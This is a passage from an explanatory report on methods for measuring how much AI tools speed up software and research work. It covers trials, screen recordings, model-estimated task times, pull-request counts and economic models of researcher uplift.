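Freezing the model and training participants are sensible measures, but both have drawbacks. A frozen model makes a year-long study easier to interpret, but the results are less relevant to the tools in use when it ends. Training reduces differences between participants but makes them less representative of untrained workers. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so they may miss difficulties that arise when researchers study agents inside such a company.

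### Carry-over and lost skill

When the same person works with and without AI, the first condition can affect performance in the second, which is called *carry-over*. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 with AI, a speedup of 1.25x, but people who have just used AI learn enough from it to do the next task by hand in 90. If half the participants start with AI and half without it, the average time by hand is 95 minutes and the measured speedup is 1.19x. Using only each person's first task gives the correct 1.25x, but it discards half the data and lets differences between people affect the comparison again. Drug trials often include a break between conditions so that the drug wears off, but a break works less well here because people don't quickly forget what they have learned.

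The order of tasks can affect the results even without any learning. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. If they did the no-AI tasks when they had the most energy, AI would look worse than it was. None of them reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues couldn't rule it out, as they could have by assigning the order at random.

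The measured speedup can also grow over months because people fall out of practice at working without AI. If a job takes eight hours with AI and ten without it, the speedup is 1.25x. If the person gets rusty and now needs twelve hours without AI, the speedup rises to 1.5x, even though they are no faster with AI than before. Rush raised this problem in his reply to Willison, saying that recruiting only very experienced AI users might produce a larger speedup partly because they had become worse at programming without it.

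There is little direct evidence on how fast people lose skills by relying on AI. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's trial scored lower on a quiz, which shows that people can fail to learn a skill when AI does the work, but not that they lose skills they already have. Measuring that loss would require testing people without AI before they start relying on it and again months later.

### Repeating the same study

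A *repeated panel* measures the same people several times. With a fixed protocol (the same kinds of task, instructions and scoring), it can separate changes that a single trial mixes together. In each round, researchers would randomly assign each task to no AI, the model from the first round or the newest model. Suppose they found these average times:

| Condition | First round | A year later |
|---|---|---|
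| No AI | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| Model from the first round | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| Newest model | Not yet released | 5 hours |

Two separate trials, each using the latest model, would measure speedups of 1.25x and 2.2x, and readers might credit the whole increase to better AI. In the panel, the task took people 8 hours with the old model at first and 7 hours a year later, so they became 1.14 times as fast with it. With the new model they took 5 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast as with the old one. The remaining factor of 1.1 arises because work without AI slowed from 10 hours to 11. Compared with the original 10 hours by hand, the speedup after a year is 2x.

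This calculation relies on the tasks being equally hard in both rounds. Participants would remember the solutions to old tasks, so researchers should draw new ones for each round at random from a common pool. Adding some new people each round would help show whether returning participants had merely got used to the test.

Ten developers took part in both of METR's trials, but the pay, tasks and tools all changed between the two, so even their results do not form a panel of this kind. Such a panel would need an AI company to keep the old model available and participants to remain willing to do some tasks without AI a year later.

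## Screen recordings, activity logs and chat transcripts

Researchers who can't find people willing to work without AI can still study records of ordinary work with AI, including screen recordings, software logs and transcripts of sessions with agents. These records help show how long tasks took with AI. Anthropic and METR have both used language models to estimate how long the tasks would have taken without it.

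### Measuring the time people spend

The simplest record is a person's own note of how long a task took, which Becker and colleagues used in METR's early-2025 trial. People may forget to subtract a lunch break, or remember a frustrating task as longer than it was. To check the notes, the researchers recalculated the slowdown from the length of the developers' screen recordings. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the notes. The developers therefore probably didn't misreport their time much more in one condition than in the other, though the check would miss any breaks that developers left in the recordings and also counted as work.

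*Labelled screen recordings* also show how people spent the time. METR had people with programming skills watch 128 recordings from the trial, 143 hours in all, and label each stretch of video as one of 27 activities, with a resolution of about ten seconds. The activities included writing code, reading documentation, running tests, writing a prompt and waiting for the AI to respond. Tidying up AI-written code had its own label, so it didn't count as ordinary coding.

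Becker and colleagues then excluded tasks on which a developer had used AI when it was not allowed, recordings that were faulty for more than a tenth of their length, and recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. That left 74 recordings lasting 84 hours, about a sixth of the developers' total working time in the trial.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the AI (about 4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up its output (about 9%). Their screens were also idle somewhat more often.

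These shares help to test explanations for the 19% slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, about 5 of the 119 minutes are spent waiting for the AI, so an AI that responded instantly would still leave a slowdown of about 14%. The recordings may undercount waiting, though. One developer said he spent time on Twitter while the AI worked, which a labeller could easily have recorded as unrelated activity.

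Some labels were partly guesses, since a still screen can mean a developer is thinking or has left the room. The sample also over-represented short tasks, because labelling is slow and METR's labellers started with the shorter recordings. Many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review, so the breakdown probably understates time spent on corrections.

Being recorded can also change how people work. One participant, writing on domenic.me, reports that he didn't get distracted easily during the trial "because someone was always watching what I was doing". The recording made AI look better than it would in ordinary work if he normally drifts off while an agent runs, or worse if he normally drifts off during tedious coding by hand.

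To study longer periods, researchers can use logs that record the time of each action. They divide the day into *activity windows* of fixed length and count every window in which the person did something. METR used ten-minute windows in a study of its staff's sessions with Claude Code and counted a window if the person typed at least one message in it.

This method is easy to apply but crude. Suppose a researcher sends an agent one message at 10:02 and another at 10:38. The method counts two 10-minute windows, or 20 minutes of work. If she spent the whole 36 minutes reading the agent's code, and the job would have taken two hours by hand, the estimated speedup is 6x but the real one is 3.3x. If she instead sent two short messages and had coffee in between, the method overstates her working time.

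### Several agents at once

"Time per task" becomes ambiguous when one person runs several agents, as some developers in METR's late-2025 trial found when they tried to report their hours. A developer could report at least three quantities: *elapsed time*, from the first instruction to the accepted result; *human attention*, the time the person spends on the task; and *agent running time*, the time the agent spends working on it.

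Suppose a researcher has three jobs that would each take her two hours by hand. Starting at 9:00, she spends ten minutes writing instructions for each of three agents, one after another. Each agent starts when its instructions are ready and works for an hour. She reads a paper until the first agent finishes at 10:10, then reviews the three results for twenty minutes each and finishes at 11:10.

| | Elapsed time | Human attention | Agent running time |
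|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Second job | 100 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Third job | 110 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Sum | 300 minutes | 90 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Six hours by hand, divided by the sum | 1.2x | 4x | 2x |

The whole batch took 130 minutes, a speedup of 2.8x. Reporting the elapsed time for each job would make AI seem barely useful, because those times overlap. The 2.8x figure is right if she would otherwise have spent the forty minutes in the middle watching the agents. If reading the paper was as useful as it would have been without three agents running, that time doesn't count as work on the jobs, and the right figure for her own productivity is 4x. Agent running time matters for the computing bill but doesn't measure how fast she works. Elapsed time matters when the next experiment has to wait for a result.

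It is also hard to measure how people divide their attention between tasks. If a researcher answers three agents within ten minutes, nobody can say exactly how much of that time went to each. METR counted such a window only once in a person's daily total. To get a figure for a single session, it divided the ten minutes equally among the sessions the person had used. The daily total doesn't depend on this arbitrary split, so it is safer to measure time per day or week than per task.

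METR's early-2025 trial was designed for people who work on one task at a time, and METR suggests that trials of this kind may understate what AI can do. The participant who writes at domenic.me says he would now write detailed descriptions of all nine of his AI tasks and run them in parallel. It wouldn't matter much if one agent wasted half an hour searching for a file, because he would be reviewing the others' work in the meantime.

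METR proposes letting participants work on several tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks to divide among agents. This makes it awkward to randomize individual tasks, because a developer may work on a task from the no-AI condition while an agent runs. The agent's interruptions would then slow down the work meant to show what happens without AI. Researchers could avoid this by randomizing whole days or weeks and measuring how much work people finish in each.

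### Estimating the missing time from conversations

Even perfect records of attention show only how long a task took with AI. A speedup factor also requires the time the task would have taken without AI, which Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude estimate in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. Their sample was 100,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

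One prompt asked Claude how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, tools and background information would need for the work Claude had done in a conversation. Another asked how many minutes the user had spent, taking into account message length, realistic reading and typing speeds, thinking time, and any directly relevant work outside the conversation. The speedup is therefore a ratio of two model estimates, not of measured times.

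By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours by hand, and Claude cut the time by about 80%, a speedup of 5x. The saving was only 20% for checking diagnostic images but about 95% for compiling information from reports. In one extreme case, users developed curriculum material in 11 minutes, compared with Claude's estimate of four and a half hours by hand. Claude also sometimes estimated that a programming job would take a person years, so Tamkin and McCrory used the median for each type of task to limit the influence of such outliers.

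They checked the estimates of time without AI in two ways. First, they reworded the prompt, for instance by asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" instead of a "skilled professional", and tested each version on 1,800 conversations. The logs of the estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, so the wording made little difference, but Claude could still be giving the same wrong answer each time.

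The second check used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects that had recorded how long each task took. Claude saw only each task's title and description. On a log scale, the correlation between its estimates and the actual times was 0.46, or 0.48 when the prompt included ten examples with their true times. The developers' estimates had a correlation of 0.67, but the developers knew the code and had seen similar tasks before.

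Tamkin and McCrory describe Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for ranking tasks from shortest to longest, where the correlations were 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. It is less fair for estimating how many times longer one task takes than another, where Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation and the developers' for about 45% (the squared correlations of the logs).

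A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high overall. If Claude estimated every task at twice its true time, the correlation would still be 1. In this test, Claude tended to overestimate times, particularly for short tasks, and to underestimate them for long ones. Suppose a letter takes 15 minutes by hand and 9 with Claude, a speedup of 1.7x. If Claude estimates that it would take 45 minutes by hand, the estimated speedup is 5x.

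The estimates of time *with* AI had no comparable check, and they may be too low because the transcripts leave out any fact-checking or rewriting the user does after the conversation ends. If a 90-minute job takes 18 minutes in the chat and another 30 minutes of checking, the time saved falls from 80% to 47%. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this problem and note that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, although those trials often tested older models.

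### From conversations to the economy

To use the conversations to estimate the gain in national productivity, Tamkin and McCrory turned to O\*NET, a catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Claude estimated how much of the working week people in each occupation spend on each task. It estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. The researchers then multiplied the log of each task's speedup by its share of working time and by the occupation's share of US wages, and added up the results. They assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

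This calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that when one part of an economy becomes more efficient, total productivity rises by roughly that gain times the part's share of the economy. In METR's reconstruction, a fivefold speedup on about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18 in logs. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8% a year, which would roughly double recent US labour productivity growth.

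Tamkin and McCrory calculate the 1.8% figure by assuming that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years but that AI never improves beyond the models of 2025. They present it as an exercise based on current usage, not a forecast.

METR objects that people bring Claude only part of the work in a catalogue entry, which could make the estimated speedup much too large. One entry for secretaries covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on these, including one hour on memos based on material that she can paste into Claude. If Claude makes writing those memos five times as fast, the same work takes 9.2 hours, a speedup of 1.09x for the whole entry. The method would assign the entry a speedup of 5x. In natural logs, that is a gain of 1.61 instead of 0.08, so the entry's contribution to the national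 figure would be about nineteen times as large as it should be.

The real error may be much smaller, because Claude may also help with the invoices and letters. Researchers can't tell from conversations alone, which don't include the documents people write without Claude. They would need to watch a sample of secretaries for a week and note which documents the secretaries wrote with and without Claude.

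Failed conversations can also inflate estimates of time saved. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes trying to get Claude to do a one-hour job, gives up and does it by hand. The job has taken 80 minutes, but an estimate that counts the conversation as a success would show a saving of 40. In a later study, Anthropic had Claude estimate whether it had succeeded, and found that its success rate was lower on tasks that would take a human longer. According to The Decoder, the company cut its productivity forecast roughly in half after taking failures into account. This correction also depends on Claude's judgement of its own work.

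### METR's study of its own staff

To measure time with AI more directly, METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, and added up the ten-minute windows in which each person typed a message. Some messages attributed to a person might have come from other agents, but a check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes.

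GPT-4o then summarised what the agent had done while keeping the code changes, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. The prompt told GPT-5 to give no credit for rejected or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. It also told GPT-5 to assume that the work had succeeded if the user moved on to another topic without complaining.

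METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

METR notes that 0.83 is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test, but the developers' estimates were compared with recorded times, and GPT-5's with other people's estimates. If human estimates have a correlation of 0.67 with actual times, and GPT-5's further errors are unrelated to those times, its correlation with actual times would be about 0.83 × 0.67, or 0.56. This is only a rough guide, since the two tests used different tasks. METR also found that the number of lines one person committed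 each day explained about 46% of the variation in GPT-5's daily estimates for that person, but this is weak support for the estimates because GPT-5 had seen the code.

The seven people's time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for variation between days. The table gives METR's best estimate for each person. The last column multiplies the hours by this factor to estimate how long each day's output would have taken by hand.

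| Staff member | Main agents running, on average | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time-savings factor | Implied hours by hand per active day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 11.6x | 132 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.3x | 26 |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1x | 20 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9x | 8 |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3x | 10 |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2x | 10 |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1x | 3 |

A used Claude Code on 26 days, so the estimates imply he produced more than a year and a half of full-time work in a month. He wrote detailed plans that let agents run alone for an hour or more, and often had over ten terminal sessions open. People who ran more agents at once generally had higher factors. Running agents in parallel may well save attention, but with seven people it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as A having more work that suits agents.

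The highest factor for any of A's sessions was 196x. In two messages, he had an agent evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, a task GPT-5 estimated would take a person 785 minutes. The factor implies that A spent about four minutes of his own time. He probably needed longer to read the results, but the log doesn't record time spent reading without typing. Such extremes don't seem to affect A's overall result much, since the mean and median of his sessions were fairly close.

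### Why the factors are a soft upper bound

The study's author calls these factors a "soft upper bound" and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. One reason is that people use agents for low-value work, including Cadillac tasks. For one staff member, code that they wouldn't have written without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time their work would have taken by hand. Suppose a day's work would take ten hours by hand and took two with AI, a factor of 5x. If 47% of those ten hours went to worthless work, the useful part would have taken 5.3 hours by hand, and the factor would fall to about 2.7x. Most such work is worth something, so the right figure would lie between 2.7x and 5x.

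GPT-5 also seems to overestimate time without AI, since its estimates were longer than the human ones in most of the 34 cases. METR's staff specialise in the work they do, so they would probably finish it sooner than a typical experienced engineer. GPT-5 assessed each session separately, so its estimates don't account for someone undoing the work in a later session or retrying something that had failed before.

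Several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of the day. All their estimates were lower than the study's, and most were below its 90% confidence intervals. If these staff overestimated AI's help, as developers in the early-2025 trial did, the transcript method overestimated the speedup by even more than the gap between the two sets of estimates.

The factors also leave out the part of the day that people spend without Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with it at a 4x speedup and four hours in meetings, where it doesn't help. Without Claude Code, the coding would take sixteen hours and the meetings would still take four, so the researcher does twenty hours of work in eight, a 2.5x speedup for the day.

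This 2.5x is uplift on new tasks, because it assumes she codes for four hours a day with AI. If she had coded for four hours a day before AI, that work would now take one hour and her old eight-hour day would take five, an uplift on old tasks of only 1.6x. Staff member G used Claude Code for about 1.3 hours a day at 2.1x. If AI didn't help with anything else, G's uplift on new tasks over an eight-hour day would be about 1.2x.

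The bound is not strict, because some errors make the estimate too low. A person who types one short message in ten minutes is counted as working for all ten. AI may also help more with other work than it does with coding. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding at 4x, two hours writing with a chatbot at 8x and two hours in meetings. Her day would have taken 34 hours without AI, so her overall speedup is 4.25x, higher than her coding speedup. METR doubts that this happened with its own staff.

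### Checking the method against a trial

The most useful check would be to run the method alongside a randomized trial, as METR suggests. Researchers would randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, and a model would estimate how long every task would take without AI. For the tasks people did without AI, researchers could compare the estimate with the recorded time. The model should see only the task description and the finished code, because only work done with AI leaves an agent transcript, so a transcript would reveal which condition the task was in.

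Suppose the model estimates that tasks in both conditions would take an average of six hours by hand, but they actually took four hours without AI and two with it. The method would give a speedup of 3x, while the trial would give 2x. Researchers would then know that the model's estimates are too high by a factor of 1.5 on tasks like these, and could correct them for thousands of tasks outside the trial.

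The correction is least reliable for the long tasks that people withhold from trials. Researchers could pay people to do a small random sample of these tasks by hand. Asking them for better estimates is a poor substitute, because even experts misjudge individual tasks in code they know well. The participant at domenic.me expected to spend 30 minutes on a performance problem that took him over four hours, and 20 minutes on a bug that took six.

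The other parts of the method also need checking. Screen recordings from a few volunteers could show how much reading and thinking the activity windows miss. METR's human labels included some failed tasks, but METR didn't separately test whether GPT-5 could tell success from failure. It could do this by asking users what they had kept. Researchers who track the factor over several years should keep the same judge or have each new model rescore the old transcripts, because a change of judge could otherwise look like a change in productivity.

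### Privacy

Records detailed enough for this work can expose passwords, private messages and unpublished research. METR told developers in the early-2025 trial that it wouldn't share their recordings outside the organisation, though staff might watch them or analyse them with private language models. In Tamkin and McCrory's study, Claude read the conversations and the researchers worked with aggregated results. This protects users but makes it hard to ask them how long a particular job took. When the researchers tested different prompts, they used only conversations that users had agreed to share.

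Leaving out sensitive records can bias the results. METR excluded transcripts with confidential information, and at an AI company those might cover much of the most important research. METR would like AI developers to analyse their own transcripts and publish the speedups. A company could run the model on its own computers and release only totals, but outsiders would have to trust that it had chosen the transcripts and the prompt fairly. Letting an outside evaluator inspect a random sample on the company's premises would reduce the need for that trust.

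Employees may also object to a system that logs every message they type, especially if their managers can see the results. Removing names isn't enough to keep people anonymous in a small group. METR identifies its staff only by letter, but colleagues could probably identify the one who spent eleven hours a day with Claude Code on 26 days of January.

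## Counts of code, commits and pull requests

Companies can measure output without logging anyone's messages, because version-control software already records who changed which code and when. These records are a form of *production telemetry*, the data that software tools create in ordinary work. They often go back years, so a company can compare its engineers' output before and after they had AI. But AI changes how much work a line of code or a pull request represents, so twice as many may not mean twice as much work.

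### What each count records

| Count | What adds to it | How AI can raise it without adding much value |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Each line that someone adds or changes | Longer code for the same job, generated tests |
| Commits | Each saved set of changes | Agents that save their work more often |
| Pull requests | Each set of changes submitted for review | One job split into several requests |
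| Merged pull requests | Each request that the project accepts | Quicker or automatic approval |
| Releases | Each version packaged for users | Features that nobody uses |

Suppose an engineer used to write a 60-line function with 20 lines of tests and submit them as one pull request. An agent now writes a 110-line function that does the same job, plus 150 lines of tests, and she submits the function and the tests in separate pull requests. She has produced 3.25 times as many lines and twice as many pull requests, but the software has gained only extra tests, which may catch bugs or may just confirm that the function does what it already does.

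Pull request counts also leave out the work that each request creates for a reviewer, and they rise faster if reviewers stop looking closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI repositories, about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a review by another person, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

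To compare work with and without AI, researchers also need to know who uses it. By the end of its study period, *Comprehension Audits* found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because developers can submit AI-written code as their own. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, instead trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions from the code itself. AI users who go undetected end up in the comparison group and make AI's effect look smaller.

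People may change how they work to raise a count. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to doubt its eightfold figure, but many companies do set targets for such counts.

### Comparing people who adopt AI at different times

After someone adopts AI, their output can rise for unrelated reasons. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 when she starts using an agent, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 24 because the company has simplified its approval process. *Difference-in-differences* uses the colleagues' change to estimate how much her output would have risen without the agent. Her output rose by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

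In most companies, people start using AI in different months, which is called *staggered adoption*. To help separate the effects of AI from those of company-wide changes, researchers line developers up by the month each one started. A simpler approval process affects everyone at once, while an effect of AI should appear in March for someone who started in March and in June for someone who started in June.

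The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as the comparison group's. The main threat is that adopters' output was already changing differently before they adopted. A developer on a growing project may write more code every month and try an agent because she is busy. Researchers can check for this by estimating the difference between the groups for each month before adoption, when it should stay constant. But the check can't detect a change that begins in the same month as adoption, for example if she installs the agent on the day a new project starts.

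The estimate can also be too low if AI's effect grows over time. Suppose Ben starts using AI in June and his output rises by 20%. Ana started in January, and her output rises by another 10% in June because she is still getting better at using it. If Ben is compared with Ana, the estimate for him is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09x, instead of 1.2x. Newer versions of the method avoid this by comparing each adopter only with people who haven't started using AI yet.

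### A company that set out to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, applied this design to 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months through AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

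The main analysis covers 564 developers, of whom 451 started using AI and 113 never did. The adopters were already far more productive before they started, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier output.

| Estimate | Rise in pull requests | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | 2.09x | Average developer in early 2025 and April 2026 |
| Baseline model, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72x | Each developer's output over time, with one adjustment for the period after the mandate |
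| Main estimate, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.46x | Adopters and colleagues in the same month |
| Average effect over all months of AI use | 1.22x | Adopters and colleagues in the same month |
| The same, using newer methods | 1.14x or 1.18x | Adopters and people who hadn't started yet |

The last two figures are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that the newer methods understate AI's effect because they treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a general trend, when heavier AI use may have caused it. Their argument is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

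In the main estimate of 1.46x, only about 12% of extra output appears when a developer first adopts AI. The rest comes from a correlation between output and the amount of AI-written code each person has accumulated. People who do more work accumulate more code, so some of the causation may run the other way. The study is good evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

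He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had reached the target without doing more work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, whereas splitting up requests would have made them smaller. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than pull requests overall. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they don't show how much the extra code was worth. The number of files in each request hardly changed, so some of the added length may simply be wordier code.

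The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. He et al. describe merge and revert rates as about flat, although the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality when the reviewing has changed this much. The revert rate (the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes) is more informative because problems can be discovered after approval, but it doesn't count defects that nobody has noticed yet.

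Counts of output also omit its cost. At one company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

He et al. regard their results as an upper limit for the industry because the company did not cap AI spending, had many new projects and pushed adoption hard. In the average-effect model, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The increase in older repositories was only 12% and not statistically significant, which fits the slowdown METR found among maintainers of mature projects in early 2025. The upper limit applies to the tools of the study period, and better agents could exceed it.

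### From lines of code to software that people use

A pull request is an intermediate step towards a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at each stage from lines of code to releases. It used public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Microsoft's data on who used Copilot. The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI in the same year may be using it privately.

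People often try new tools when they are busy, so the researchers also required each matched developer to have opened a pull request on the corresponding date. To see how much bias from busy periods remained, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that increase.

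| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All AI tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3x |

The last column includes agents that work on their own, and its 2.8x for commits is the paper's headline rise of 180%. Demirer and colleagues calculated that rise by adding percentages from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to percentages from others who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the whole rise.

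The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters because AI raised commits most among the least active developers. Adding up the effects in the same way for the most active quarter of developers gives a rise of about 90% instead of 180%.

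Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to *weak links*, stages where people still have to do work that AI hasn't sped up. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage's output rises by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by

(0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the formula's two parameters, including an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Applied four more times, it predicts a 9% rise in releases, compared with the measured 10%. In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents had a larger effect on releases, probably because they also help with later stages.

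The model fits well, but it has two adjustable parameters and only five results to match. Much of the shrinkage occurs between lines of code and files, where longer code could explain it without any human bottleneck. The estimate for releases covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI, and software begun during the study's 30 weeks may be released after the study ended. Still, commits and pull requests rose much more than releases did, and longer code can't easily explain that.

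The effect seems to shrink again when software reaches its users. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps collected roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps were also roughly stable on Google Play, and downloads of new browser extensions from Google's store continued an earlier fall.

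Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit. That seems right for most apps meant for the public, although some may need more than three months to find users. But people also build software for themselves or a few colleagues, and a script that runs one important experiment can be valuable to a research team even if nobody uses it again. The 30% rise in releases therefore can't be used as an estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

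### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Anthropic's eightfold figure is for lines of merged code per person, the type of count that rose most in Demirer's study. Anthropic applies it to the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that it is an average across contributors and may not describe the median contributor. The average includes anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so it would fall if salespeople started submitting small changes.

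In July 2026 Kwa tried to infer *researcher uplift* from this figure. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output, including work other than coding. His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for combining two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that this was half and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In this model researchers keep dividing their time equally, so the amount of other work stays the same. If code rises eightfold and every line is as useful as before, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

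The result depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. Uplift is 1.87x if that share was 30% and 4.29x if it was 70%. Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it.

A Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. Kwa therefore also tried a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which allows other values and leads to the same formula for uplift as Cunningham's. If AI makes an hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, uplift *U* and the rise in code *M* are

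*U* = [β*g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

For example, when σ is 2 and β is one half, *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and *M* = *g*²/*U*. Setting *M* to 8 gives *g* = 4.8 and *U* = 2.91. The table shows Kwa's results for other values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
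| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in code requires an enormous speedup per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup produces eight times as much code.

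This works so well only because the figure happens to be near 8. For small changes in the elasticity around 1, the percentage change in uplift is proportional to −ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2, which is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4. If Anthropic's figure rose to 20, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4x to 6x. The method will become less precise if the company's code output keeps growing.

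Kwa rules out elasticities below 0.5 because they imply implausible speedups. At Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25, an hour of coding at Anthropic would have to be about 270 times as productive as before. The two elasticities aren't strictly comparable, since Demirer's describes the stages of producing software and holds human effort fixed. But if code and other research work are anywhere near as hard to substitute for each other as those stages are, much of Anthropic's extra code can't be as useful as the old code.

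### Correcting for less useful code

Kwa considers several reasons why the extra code might be worth less. One is that AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, and AI now makes them 22.6 times as fast at unimportant code and 2.8 times as fast at important code. Total code still rises eightfold, but researcher uplift falls to 2.49x. For other plausible splits, Kwa gets an uplift between 2.33x and 2.66x.

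AI-written code may also be longer. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa estimates that they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing 8 by 1.83 to correct for this leaves 4.4 times as much code. In the model that distinguishes more important from less important code, this gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

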